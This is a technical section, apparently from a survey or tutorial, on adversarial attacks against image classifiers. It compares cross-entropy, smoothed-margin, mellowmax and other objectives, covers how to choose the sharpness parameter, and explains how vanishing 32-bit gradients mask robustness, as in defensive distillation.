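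In exact arithmetic, an evaluator can therefore turn a cross-entropy attack into the smoothed-margin attack by multiplying the logits by β. The gradient of S_β differs from the gradient of this scaled cross-entropy only in size, and the choice of β determines its direction.

The gradient's size matters when an attack adds another term to the objective, as Carlini and Wagner's search for the smallest change does. Their untargeted candidates f1, f4 and f5 are all functions of p_y, which is 1/(1 + exp(S_1)), so at any given input their nonzero gradients all point in the same direction as the gradient of S_1. The three blend the rivals in the same way, so the blending can't explain why their results differed so much.

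Ding and colleagues use the identity to justify replacing the smoothed margin with cross-entropy when they update the model's parameters. The two gradients are parallel for a single input, but a training step sums the gradients of many inputs. The factor 1 − p_y differs between inputs, so cross-entropy gives relatively more weight to those on which the model does badly. This doesn't affect an attack, which treats each input separately.

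The smoothed margin at β = 1 also has the weaknesses of cross-entropy. In the ten-class example, S_1 is 2.09 on input A, which the model classifies correctly, and 0.04 on input B, which it misclassifies, so an attacker who maximises S_1 prefers A. At β = 10 the smoothed margin is still higher on A (0.12) than on B (0.04). At β = 20 it is 0.01 on A and 0.04 on B, so the attacker chooses B.

Robey and colleagues give a second example, in which the two rivals' logits increase in opposite directions. The input has two coordinates, and the logits are −x₂ for the true class, −x₁ for the first rival and x₁ for the second. The attack starts at (0, −1) with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. Increasing x₁ raises one rival's logit as much as it lowers the other's, so their contributions cancel and the gradient of cross-entropy points along x₂. Cross-entropy is maximised within the budget at (0, −0.2), which the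 model still classifies correctly with M = −0.2. Targeting either rival alone produces a misclassified input with M = 0.13.

In this example, the smoothed margin is x₂ + (1/β) log(exp(βx₁) + exp(−βx₁)). Its maximiser is the same failed point for every β up to 1.25. With a larger β, the maximiser moves towards one of the rivals, but a gradient attack from (0, −1) still can't leave the line x₁ = 0, because the two weights stay equal along it. A random starting point would break the symmetry, and the hard margin would too if the software resolves the tie by picking one rival.

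### The entropy form and a sign error

Log-sum-exp is also the solution of a maximisation problem. Let λ be any set of non-negative weights on the rivals that add up to 1. Choosing λ to maximise the weighted average Σ λ_j m_j puts all the weight on the leading rival and gives M. Now add a reward for spreading the weight, based on the entropy H(λ) = −Σ λ_j log λ_j:

S_β = max over λ of ( Σ λ_j m_j + H(λ)/β )

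To check this, note that log w_j = β m_j − β S_β by the definition of the softmax weights. Substituting for m_j shows that the expression in brackets equals

S_β − (1/β) Σ λ_j log(λ_j / w_j)

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between λ and w, which measures how much the two sets of weights differ. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so the maximum is S_β, reached when λ = w. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) likewise describes softmax both as the solution of an entropy-regularised problem and as the gradient of log-sum-exp.

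The entropy H(λ) lies between 0 and log(K − 1), so adding H(λ)/β raises the maximum by between 0 and log(K − 1)/β. This proves the bounds on S_β a second time.

Robey and colleagues use the entropy form in an appendix to smooth their own attack, Best Targeted Attack (BETA), which attacks every rival separately and keeps the best result. They state that the hard maximum is greater than or equal to the entropy-smoothed one, because entropy is positive. But their formula adds the entropy, so its being positive proves the opposite inequality. They then describe the smoothed objective as a lower bound that preserves the attacker's guarantee, when it is in fact an upper bound. (They also call their parameter μ a temperature, although it acts as the sharpness β.)

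The mistake is awkward because the paper's main objection to cross-entropy is that an attacker should not maximise an upper bound, but it does not harm the attack. BETA gives each rival its own altered copy of the input, and log-sum-exp rises whenever any gap rises, so the best copies are still those that maximise each gap separately. The guarantee for the unsmoothed attack therefore still holds. An attack that maximises S_β with a single shared input does not have this guarantee, as the two examples above show.

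The smoothed objective is an upper bound on the hard maximum M, and subtracting log(K − 1)/β from it gives a lower bound. Subtracting a constant changes neither the gradient nor the maximiser, so an attacker ends up at the same input by maximising either bound. Whether a surrogate lies above or below M therefore doesn't by itself determine whether it is suitable for an attack.

The excess affects which input maximises the objective only if it varies between inputs. For the smoothed margin it varies by at most log(K − 1)/β, so an exact maximiser of S_β has a hard margin within that distance of the largest attainable within the budget. If some input within the budget has M above log(K − 1)/β, the maximiser of S_β must be an adversarial example. With ten classes and β = 1, this requires an attainable margin of more than 2.20. As with M itself, the guarantee covers only the exact maximiser.

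### Mellowmax and what it certifies

The corrected lower bound has a name. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it as mellowmax, which takes the average of the exponentials instead of their sum. For the gaps it is

S_β − log(K − 1)/β = (1/β) log( (1/(K − 1)) Σ over j ≠ y of exp(β m_j) )

Mellowmax is never greater than M, and it equals M when all the rivals tie. If S_β > log(K − 1)/β, mellowmax is positive, so M is positive too and the model misclassifies the input. If S_β ≤ 0, the model classifies the input correctly, counting an exact tie as correct. Between these values, S_β alone doesn't determine whether the input is misclassified. Input A falls in this range, since its S_1 of 2.09 is just below log 9 = 2.20.

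At β = 1, S_1 equals log((1 − p_y)/p_y), so the certificate's condition, S_1 > log(K − 1), holds exactly when p_y is below 1/K. Some rival class must then have a probability above 1/K. The equivalent threshold for ordinary cross-entropy is log K, or 2.30 with ten classes. An attacker who can see the logits does not need the certificate, because they can compute M and determine exactly whether a rival class scores higher than the true one. The certificate is more useful for interpreting a reported loss when the logits are not available.

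Mellowmax and S_β also differ as β approaches zero. S_β grows without limit when there are at least two rivals, because log(K − 1)/β does, whereas Asadi and Littman show that mellowmax approaches the plain average. Zhang and colleagues in effect use this average in an attack. Their relative cross-entropy is the cross-entropy of the true class minus the average cross-entropy over all classes. The log-sum-exp terms cancel, leaving the average logit minus the true logit, which is (K − 1)/K times the average gap. In their three-class example, the gradient is (−0.66, 0.33, 0.33), so the slopes for both rivals are equal. They chose this loss to push the true class as far down the ranking as possible, which is a different goal from getting one rival past it.

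### Other smooth maxima

A more obvious way to smooth the maximum is to average the gaps with the softmax weights, giving Σ w_j m_j. This is the Boltzmann-weighted average, which some papers also call "softmax". By the entropy form, it equals S_β − H(w)/β, so it is at most M and within log(K − 1)/β of M. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) also proves the second bound.

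Its drawback is that raising a gap can lower the average. The slope with respect to gap j is

w_j ( 1 + β(m_j − Σ w_k m_k) )

which is negative for any rival more than 1/β below the average. A trailing rival that gains ground also gains weight, and the extra weight on a low value can outweigh the gain. In the dog picture at β = 1, the average is −1.02 and the slope for ship is −0.046, so an attack would try to lower the ship logit. The smoothed margin gives ship a slope of +0.023. Asadi and Littman rejected the Boltzmann average for a related reason: small changes to its inputs can produce a larger change in its output. In a small decision problem with two states, a standard learning algorithm that used it never settled on stable values. With mellowmax or log-sum-exp, the output never changes by more than the largest change in any input.

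A p-norm, (Σ |a_j|^p)^(1/p), also approaches a maximum as p grows, but of the absolute values. Before an attack succeeds, all the gaps are normally negative, so the largest absolute value belongs to the rival that is farthest behind. For the dog picture, a high p-norm of the gaps is close to 4.00, the absolute value of the ship gap. According to the gradient formula in Roth and colleagues, each slope has the sign of its entry, so maximising the norm would push the rivals farther back. Taking exponentials first avoids this by making all the entries positive, and the logarithm of the p-norm of exp(m_j) is exactly the log-sum-exp S_β with β = p.

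Log-sum-exp gives every rival class some weight, even one that scores far below the highest. In *Optimal Approximation*, Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020) construct a piecewise-linear alternative that gives zero weight to any option more than a chosen distance δ below the best. They show that, as the number of options grows, its weights can be less sensitive to input changes than softmax weights that come equally close to the maximum on average.

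The bounds for the piecewise-linear weights don't establish an advantage over softmax for the numbers of classes in common image datasets. In ℓ2 distance, they guarantee that the weights move at most 4/δ times as far as the inputs. With K classes, softmax weights need a sharpness of at most log(K − 1)/δ to keep their average within δ of the maximum. Nair's result then guarantees that they move at most log(K − 1)/(2δ) times as far as the inputs, which is 3.45/δ for 1,000 classes. The piecewise-linear guarantee is tighter only above about 3,000 classes.

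## Choosing the sharpness parameter

A low β spreads the gradient over many rival classes, so an attack can raise the smoothed margin by bringing all of them a little closer to the true class without any overtaking it. Raising β concentrates the gradient on the highest-scoring rival and brings the objective closer to the hard margin. However, the curvature grows in proportion to β, and the gradient again changes abruptly when a different rival becomes the highest-scoring, as it does with the hard margin. The right β depends on the number of classes, the size of the logits and the attack's step size.

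### A rule of thumb

The weights on the rivals depend on β only through its product with the differences between gaps. A sensible β therefore has to start from the size of those differences. Suppose the leading rival is typically g logits ahead of the others. A reasonable starting value is

β = log(K − 1)/g

At this value of β, the smoothed margin exceeds the hard margin by at most g. If all the other rivals trail the leading one by exactly g, the leader gets just over half of the weight (53% with ten classes). A much lower β would give most of the weight to the trailing rivals, and a much higher one would leave them with almost none.

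The same formula gives a value of β above which the smoothed margin S_β is sure to rank two inputs in the same order as the hard margin M. Suppose M is higher on input B than on input A by Δ. S_β is at least M(B) on B and at most M(A) + log(K − 1)/β on A, so any β above log(K − 1)/Δ ranks B higher. The table gives this threshold.

| Difference in M | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
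| 1 logit | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 logit | 22 | 46 | 69 |

These values allow for the worst case, in which all the rivals tie on input A. A lower β is often enough.

The step size sets a rough upper limit on β. If one step changes the difference between two gaps by d, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of exp(βd). With β = 1/d this factor is about 2.7, so the gradient at the start of the step still approximates the gradient at the end fairly well. With β = 10/d the factor is about 22,000, and the smoothed margin behaves much like the hard one. In the two-pixel example, the first step changes the difference between the cat and horse gaps by 0.12 or 0.32, depending on which way the second pixel moves. This suggests a β between 3 and 8, and the smoothed attack takes the better first step at any β below about 14.

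The β needed to rank inputs correctly can be too large to keep the objective smooth over a step. With ten classes, ranking inputs that differ by one logit can require a β of up to 2.2. At that value, a step should change the differences between gaps by less than about 0.46. An attack with larger steps has to give up either the smoothness or the ranking.

An evaluator should also measure the logits before copying a β from another paper. Zhang and colleagues report that, for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, the standard deviation across the ten logits averages 7.73 for a ResNet-20 and 3.49 for a VGG-19. β = 1 on the ResNet-20 is therefore about as sharp as β = 2.2 on the VGG-19.

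The differences can be much larger when training also uses a temperature. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025) divided the logits by a temperature of up to 100 during training, then attacked the undivided logits. For a CIFAR-10 network trained at temperature 100, this makes the attack's cross-entropy 100 times as sharp as the training loss. The network kept 94.29% accuracy under PGD on cross-entropy but 37.32% under a C-W attack with the same budget, so most of its apparent robustness to PGD came from the attack's poor scaling.

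Scores can also be unusually small. In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) attack a classifier that compares each input with stored categories and picks the one with the highest score. They replace this choice with a softmax so that the attack has a gradient to follow. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, β = 1 would give the best category at most about 2.7 times the weight of the worst, so a useful β has to be far larger.

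### Ten classes and two inputs

The ten-class example from the first section, in which cross-entropy is higher on the correctly classified input A than on the misclassified input B, shows how high β may have to be. Robey and colleagues define the example for any number of classes and any small offset, which is how far two of the probabilities on each input are from an even split. The first section uses an offset of 0.01.

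On A, eight rivals have a gap of −0.095 and one has −0.201. On B, the only serious rival has a gap of 0.040, which is also the value of S_β for every β. The smoothed margin therefore ranks the two inputs equally when

8 exp(−0.095β) + exp(−0.201β) = exp(0.040β)

The solution is β ≈ 15.5. For smaller β, the smoothed margin ranks the harmless input A ahead of the successful input B, and for larger β it ranks B ahead. The ranking under cross-entropy with the same sharpness reverses at the same point. The general threshold log(K − 1)/Δ gives 16.2, which is only slightly higher than necessary because nearly all the rivals on A are tied.

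A smaller offset requires a larger β. With an offset of 0.001, the hard margins on A and B differ by 0.014, and the smoothed margin ranks them correctly only above β ≈ 151. For any fixed β, a small enough offset makes the smoothed ranking wrong. In practice, these near-ties matter mainly for images that the attack can barely push over the decision boundary. An evaluator who wants to catch those images needs a higher β than one who is attacking a weak model.

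### Three classes and an ℓ2 budget

In the other example by Robey and colleagues, the attack has to move through a space of inputs, so both the starting point and the objective matter. The logits are −x₂ for the true class and −x₁ and x₁ for the two rivals. Within an ℓ2 budget of 0.8 around the original input (0, −1), cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), which is correctly classified.

Raising x₂ always raises the smoothed margin, so its maximiser lies on the edge of the ball. Let φ be the angle between the perturbation and the x₂ axis. The perturbation is then (0.8 sin φ, 0.8 cos φ), and the smoothed margin is

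S_β = −1 + 0.8 cos φ + (1/β) log(2 cosh(0.8β sin φ))

Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives

tanh(0.8β sin φ) = tan φ

The angle φ = 0 always solves this equation. For small angles, the left side is about 0.8βφ and the right side is about φ, so other solutions appear only when 0.8β > 1, or β > 1.25. They come in pairs, one on each side of the axis, and when they exist, they are the maximisers.

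The maximiser must move some way off the axis before the attack succeeds. The hard margin on the edge is −1 + 0.8(cos φ + sin φ), which becomes positive at φ = 17.1°. The maximiser reaches that angle at β ≈ 1.35.

| β | Angle of the maximiser | Hard margin there |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.25 | 0° | −0.20 |
| 1.3 | 12.3° | −0.05 |
| 1.5 | 25.2° | 0.06 |
| 2 | 36.5° | 0.12 |
| 5 | 44.8° | 0.13 |
| Hard margin | 45° | 0.13 |

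The general guarantee is much more conservative here. It covers only cases where (log 2)/β is below the best attainable margin of 0.13, which requires β above about 5.3.

These thresholds depend entirely on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all three logits by 1.4 would leave the model's decisions unchanged, but the maximiser of ordinary cross-entropy would become an adversarial example. This case therefore shows that β = 1 is slightly too low for logits of this size, not that cross-entropy is always a bad objective for such a classifier.

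An attack that starts exactly at (0, −1) stays on the axis at every β, as the previous section explained. A random start breaks the tie between the rivals, but this helps only if β is high enough. Suppose the attack takes normalised steps of length 0.2 and has reached the edge of the ball close to the axis. Each step multiplies its small distance from the axis by 0.8 + 0.16β. At β = 1 the factor is 0.96, so the attack drifts back towards the failed point. At β = 2 the distance grows by 12% per step, and at β = 10 it more than doubles. When β is just above the threshold, the objective can therefore have a good maximiser that the attack still takes many steps to find.

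The failure at low β also depends on the shape of the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack can raise x₂ and move x₁ as far as possible at the same time. The smoothed margin rises with both x₂ and |x₁|, so at every β its maximisers are the same two corners of the ball that maximise the hard margin.

### Raising β during the run

An attack can start with a low β, so that early steps take several rivals into account, and finish with a high one, so that the final objective agrees closely with the hard margin. It can raise β in line with the upper limit of about 1/d. When an attack halves its step size, as APGD does when progress stalls, each step changes the gaps by about half as much, so the attack can double β and keep the same degree of smoothness from step to step.

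Starting with a low β seems to do little harm in the three-class example. With the step length above, 50 steps at β = 1 shrink a small initial distance from the axis to 13% of its size. If β then rises to 10, the attack recovers that distance in three steps and goes on to reach an adversarial example. This works only because the random start was not exactly on the axis.

Changing β during an attack makes objective values harder to compare across steps. S_β falls as β rises, even if the input stays the same. In the dog picture with three rivals, it falls from −0.23 at β = 1 to −0.87 at β = 10, and APGD would treat this as a loss of progress. Mellowmax rises from −1.33 to −0.98 over the same range, which would look like an improvement. The attack should therefore recompute the value of its best stored input whenever β changes, or use the hard margin to compare inputs.

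No published attack appears to have tested a rising β against a fixed one. The closest evidence comes from *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, where runs that switched between cross-entropy and a margin loss always beat runs that used only one. For an attack with sign steps, switching between these losses is roughly a jump between β = 1 and a very high β. The result suggests that mixing sharpness levels can help, but it doesn't show that a gradual increase is better than an abrupt change.

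### A temperature sweep on an ordinary network

Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature T by which an attack divides the logits before computing cross-entropy. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images from a 2017 competition and a ResNet-50 without adversarial training. The attack started from the clean image and took 20 sign steps of 4/255 within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. Apart from rounding, it takes the same steps as an attack on the smoothed margin with β = 1/T.

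After the attack, the true class was ranked by logit among the 1,000 classes. A rank of 1 means the model still chose the true class, and a rank of 1,000 means the true class had the lowest logit.

| Objective | β | Mean rank of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| C-W loss | limit of high β | 55.53 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1/100 | 100 | 76.89 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1/8 | 8 | 346.74 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1/4 | 4 | 393.98 |
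| Cross-entropy, T = 1/2 | 2 | 491.71 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 1 | 752.90 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 0.5 | 947.48 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 4 | 0.25 | 987.93 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 8 | 0.125 | 999.60 |
| Relative cross-entropy | limit of low β | 1,000.0 |

As T grows, the weights on the wrong classes become equal, and the gradient direction approaches that of relative cross-entropy (RCE). As T shrinks, the weight concentrates on the highest-scoring wrong class, and the direction approaches that of the C-W loss. However, when T is small, the gradient may round to zero in floating-point arithmetic while the true class still has the highest score.

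The C-W entry is doubtful because the paper's main comparison of losses gives C-W a mean rank of 391.40, and two other tables give 390.00. If the value near 391 is right, the C-W loss performs like cross-entropy at β = 4, and the much lower rank at β = 100 needs another explanation. Rounding is a plausible one. At β = 100, a logit lead of 1 becomes a lead of 100, and wherever the gradient then rounds to zero, the attack cannot start. The true class stays in first place, which lowers the mean rank. The entries from β = 4 down to β = 0.125 look more reliable because they change steadily and the value at β = 1 matches the main comparison's value for cross-entropy.

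Even a flawless sweep of this kind would not show which β finds the most adversarial examples. In the main comparison, the C-W loss, cross-entropy and RCE all fooled the network on every image, and did so again with a budget of 4/255. The objectives differed only in how far the true class fell once it was no longer the top prediction.

The low-β limit is good at pushing the true class down because RCE is the average logit minus the true logit, and the average logit is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues found that an image's logits add up to almost exactly zero in a wide range of networks. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the sum averages 0.01, while the absolute values add up to about 1,830. Maximising RCE therefore amounts to lowering the true logit, regardless of how the other logits change.

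Lowering the true logit is enough if the attack can bring it below zero. Because the logits average zero, some rival must then have a positive logit, so the model misclassifies the input. The attack can do this easily on an ordinary network with a large perturbation budget. On a robust model with a small budget, it may lower the true logit but not as far as zero, and success then depends heavily on whether one particular rival is close enough to overtake it.

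Zhang and colleagues also found that RCE was slower than cross-entropy, fooling the network less often in the first few steps. This fits the idea that a low β puts part of the gradient on classes that have no chance of becoming the network's prediction.

Their transfer attacks show more clearly that pushing the true class further down the ranking does not reliably fool a second network on more images. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the mean rank of the true class was 15 with the C-W loss, 34 with cross-entropy and 72 with RCE, but the success rate stayed between 75.4% and 76.5%. On CIFAR-10, RCE pushed the true class furthest down but had the lowest success rate on all four networks tested. For example, it fooled a VGG-19 on 96.1% of images, compared with 98.4% for both other losses. On CIFAR-100, RCE had the highest success rate against a VGG-19, at 96.4%, compared with 93.7% for cross-entropy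 and 91.6% for the C-W loss.

### Temperature and targeted transfer

The case for a low β is stronger for targeted transfer attacks, which try to make an unseen model choose one particular wrong class. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested temperatures from 0.5 to 100 on the same kind of ImageNet-style dataset, with a perturbation budget of 16 colour levels and up to 300 steps. The smoothed maximum covers every class except the target, including the true class. The table gives the share of images that the unseen model assigned to the target class after 300 steps.

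| Objective | β | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 2 | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 1 | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 0.5 | 67.7% | 1.6% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 0.2 | 77.8% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 0.1 | 77.0% | 11.7% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 0.05 | 74.3% | 13.8% |
| Target's logit alone | – | 71.8% | 13.9% |

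With ResNet-50 as the source model, lowering β from 1 to 0.2 (raising the temperature from 1 to 5) nearly doubled the success rate. With VGG-16 as the source, success kept rising at still lower values of β. The advantage of a lower β also grew with the length of the attack. After 20 steps from ResNet-50, lowering β from 1 to 0.2 raised the success rate only from 27.0% to 33.3%.

At very high temperatures, the results approach those of an attack that only raises the target's logit. Weng and colleagues derive this by noting that all the probabilities become nearly equal and the classifier's weight vectors sum to almost zero. That attack is the targeted counterpart of RCE, which in effect only lowers the true logit.

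Weng and colleagues attribute the improvement to vanishing gradients. With ordinary cross-entropy, the target logit's lead over its competitors stops growing at about 10, which they explain by the target's probability coming close to 1. But their attack rescales each gradient to a fixed size before adding it to the momentum, and then uses only the signs of the result. With one serious competitor, a lead of 10 shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 20,000, which is far too little to round it to zero. The shrinkage alone should therefore make little difference.

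The blend of competitors is a more likely cause. A competitor that trails the strongest one by five logits has less than 1% of the strongest one's weight at β = 1, but 37% at β = 0.2. A second model may rank the competitors differently, so an example that beats many of them by a wide margin is more likely to work on that model.

This explanation fits another of their experiments, in which they varied how highly the first model ranked the target class. When the target was the second most likely class, ordinary cross-entropy succeeded on 77.4% of images and temperature 5 on 91.3%. When the target was the least likely of the 1,000 classes, the rates were 7.0% and 58.8%, and temperature 10 reached 62.5%.

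Weng and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by the difference between the two largest ones at every step, to avoid choosing a temperature. This effectively sets β to one over the current lead, so β falls as the target's lead grows. The method matched or beat a fixed temperature in many of the transfers, including VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, where its success rate was 14.5%. It did much worse on unlikely targets, with a success rate of only 23.0% for the least likely class.

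The adaptive rule doesn't make the gradient smooth. After the division, the two largest logits differ by exactly 1, however close they were before. The largest therefore always has 2.7 times the weight of the runner-up, and the weights still jump when the two swap places. An evaluator who wants β to adapt to the model should base it on a typical lead over many images, which doesn't shrink to zero when two logits tie on one image.

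Transfer is also a different goal from measuring white-box robust accuracy. The values of β that worked best for transfer, mostly between 0.05 and 0.2, are far below those needed in the ranking examples.

### Adversarially trained models

The most useful experiment for robustness evaluation would vary β on models trained to resist attacks. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues came closest in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021). They multiplied the logits by factors from 0.01 to 100 before computing cross-entropy, so the factor equals β. They attacked three CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. One was trained with standard adversarial training, one with "friendly" adversarial training (FAT), which uses milder adversarial examples, and one with GAIRAT, which gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary.

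The next table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step attack and under a 40-step attack with five random starts. The figures for β = 1 come from the papers on the training methods.

| Training method | 20 steps, β = 1 | 20 steps, β = 10 | Longer attack, β = 1 | Longer attack, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| FAT | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
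| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Across the full range, the attack was strongest at β = 1 for the first two models and at β = 10 for GAIRAT. Testing only ordinary cross-entropy would have made GAIRAT look like the most robust of the three, although at its worst β it was the least robust.

Hitaj and colleagues attribute the GAIRAT result to gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack. Low sharpness is a more specific possible explanation. If training with these weights leaves the logits close together, β = 1 is too low, and cross-entropy raises many rival logits at once, as on input A. Multiplying the logits by 10 would then concentrate the attack on the leading rivals.

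The figures for the other two models can't be due to sharpness alone. At β = 10, the smoothed margin of a ten-class model is within 0.22 of the hard margin, and attacks on the hard margin usually work about as well as cross-entropy, so the jump of more than 20 points for FAT is far too large for sharpness to explain. The longer attack also did slightly worse than the short one on that model, which suggests that the gradient was often unusable. Hitaj and colleagues attribute the increase to weaker gradients. They computed the scaled cross-entropy, whose gradient can round to zero when the true class is well ahead, so their sweep mixes the effects of β and rounding.

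*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) repeated the test on more training methods, with factors of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. The robust accuracy of GAIRAT and another method, MAIL, again tended to fall as the factor rose. But for the paper's own training method, a higher factor did not necessarily lower accuracy, and AutoAttack still found more adversarial examples than the scaled attack did. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* also found that rescaling the logits of an adversarially trained model considerably changed its accuracy under PGD.

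No sweep of β on adversarially trained deep networks seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, and none of the older sweeps computed the smoothed margin in the numerically stable form, so the best β for a robust model is still an open question. An evaluator can answer it for a particular model by running the stable version at a few values, such as one third of log(K − 1)/g, log(K − 1)/g itself and three times log(K − 1)/g, with the same starting points and number of steps. Counting an image as broken if any run succeeds also gives a lower robust accuracy than any single run, unless one run already breaks every image that the others break.

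## When large logits make the gradient vanish

Multiplying all of a model's logits by ten leaves its decisions unchanged but changes how an attack behaves. The weights in the smoothed margin depend on β m_j, so only the product of β and the logit scale affects them. An attack at β = 1 on the rescaled model takes the same sign steps as an attack at β = 10 on the original. In exact arithmetic, dividing β by ten restores the original steps.

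Floating-point rounding affects cross-entropy far more than the smoothed margin. The cross-entropy gradient contains the factor 1 − p_y, which shrinks exponentially as the true class's logit grows relative to the others. Once the gradient rounds to zero, the attack stops changing the input and the model looks robust. This form of gradient masking is caused by the scale of the logits alone.

### Cross-entropy in 32-bit arithmetic

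Suppose the true class's logit exceeds one other class's by Δ, and the remaining classes have negligible probability. Then 1 − p_y = 1/(1 + exp(Δ)), and the exact derivatives of cross-entropy are −(1 − p_y) for the true logit and 1 − p_y for the other. The table compares these with the values obtained in 32-bit arithmetic when code computes the true logit's derivative as p_y − 1.

| Lead Δ | Exact 1 − p_y | True logit, 32-bit | Rival logit, 32-bit |
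|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

The true logit's slope vanishes at a smaller lead than the rival's. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so once the lead exceeds about 17, p_y rounds to exactly 1 and the true logit's slope becomes zero. The rival's slope is not computed as a difference from 1, so it stays nonzero until it falls below the smallest positive number the format can hold, about 10⁻⁴⁵, at a lead of about 103. Between these two leads, the attack still pushes the rival's logit up but no longer pushes the true one down.

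In practice, the whole gradient can vanish at a smaller lead. Some hardware replaces numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ with zero, which corresponds to a lead of 87. Code that averages the loss over a batch of 100 images also divides each gradient by 100, which lowers the threshold by another 4.6 logits.

For a sign attack the failure is abrupt. A slope of 10⁻⁴⁰ still produces a full step, while a slope of zero produces none.

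The smoothed margin avoids the problem because it leaves the true class out of the sum, so its weights add up to 1 however large the true class's lead is. At an extreme scale it becomes the hard margin, whose gradient is still usable. But the code has to remove the true logit before computing the log-sum-exp, because recovering S_1 from the probabilities, as log((1 − p_y)/p_y), gives minus infinity when p_y rounds to 1.

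### Defensive distillation

The best-known case is defensive distillation, a defence from the mid-2010s. The defender trains a first network with a softmax that divides the logits by a high temperature T, then labels the training images with that network's output probabilities. The defender trains a second network of the same size on these labels at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 to classify new images.

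Carlini and Wagner rebuilt defensive distillation with temperature T = 100, the value that had seemed most effective. Training at this temperature divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to make confident predictions. On average, the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one. At temperature 1, the logits are no longer divided by 100, and they were so large that 32-bit arithmetic rounded most cross-entropy gradients to zero.

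The original tests of defensive distillation had therefore measured the effect of gradients rounding to zero. On MNIST, the success rate of an earlier attack fell from 91% at temperature T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the logits succeeded on every image, and the average size of the change it needed had almost no correlation with T between 1 and 100 (−0.05). Distillation did have some effect on CIFAR-10, where the average change needed rose from 0.33 to 0.60 in ℓ2 distance.

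Cross-entropy also worked again once the attacker divided the logits by T. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this for an early attack that minimises cross-entropy together with the distance. They could not explain why the same division failed for the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single sign step.

Attacks that use logits can also fail. One older attack picks pixels by comparing their effect on the target's logit with their total effect on all the other logits. It rejects a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, even though the least likely class has no chance of becoming the prediction. The attack in effect weights all the competing classes equally, as the smoothed margin does when β is close to zero, and it failed on distilled networks.

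The networks that Xuan and colleagues trained at high temperatures show the same pattern without the distillation step. They argue that attacking at temperature 1 leaves the gradients at full strength, but it shrinks them once the logits have grown to suit a high temperature. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 at T = 10 kept 0.56% accuracy under PGD on cross-entropy, and one trained at T = 30 kept 91.09%. Under the C-W attack, they kept 39.79% and 43.35%. The gain of about 90 points under cross-entropy, compared with less than four under C-W, suggests vanishing gradients. Even the C-W figures probably overstate robustness, since that attack left 19.19% accuracy on the network trained at T = 1, where PGD left none.

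### Zero loss in ordinary networks

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found the same failure in conventionally trained networks, even without a special defence. They attacked a small CIFAR-10 network, trained without regularisation, with a single sign step of 8/255. Before the attack, the predicted class led the runner-up by an average of 7.20 logits on inputs where the attack succeeded and 18.73 on inputs where it failed. A lead of 18.73 is enough for p_y to round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The average gradient was about 60 times smaller on the inputs where the attack failed.

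An attack that used another network's gradients did slightly better than the direct attack, leaving 13.22% accuracy instead of 14.04%. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, so this is a common sign of gradient masking.

Lee and Chandrakasan tried two remedies on a network of this kind. One divided the logits by a constant. The other replaced the true label in the loss with the second most likely class and attacked towards that class. The table gives the network's accuracy under each attack. Plain PGD got extra random starts so that it had as many attempts as the corrected attacks.

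| Change to the attack | One sign step, ℓ∞ 8/255 | PGD, ℓ2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.04% | 3.82% |
| Logits divided by 10 | 3.51% | 0.11% |
| Logits divided by 50 | 4.40% | 0.28% |
| Logits divided by 100 | 4.51% | 0.28% |
| Aimed at the second most likely class | 3.08% | 0.03% |

Dividing by 10 worked better than dividing by 100. Any of these divisors restores the gradient, but a larger one also lowers the effective β and spreads the gradient over rival classes with much lower logits. Targeting the class with the second-highest logit works because targeted cross-entropy then has almost the same gradient as the hard margin.

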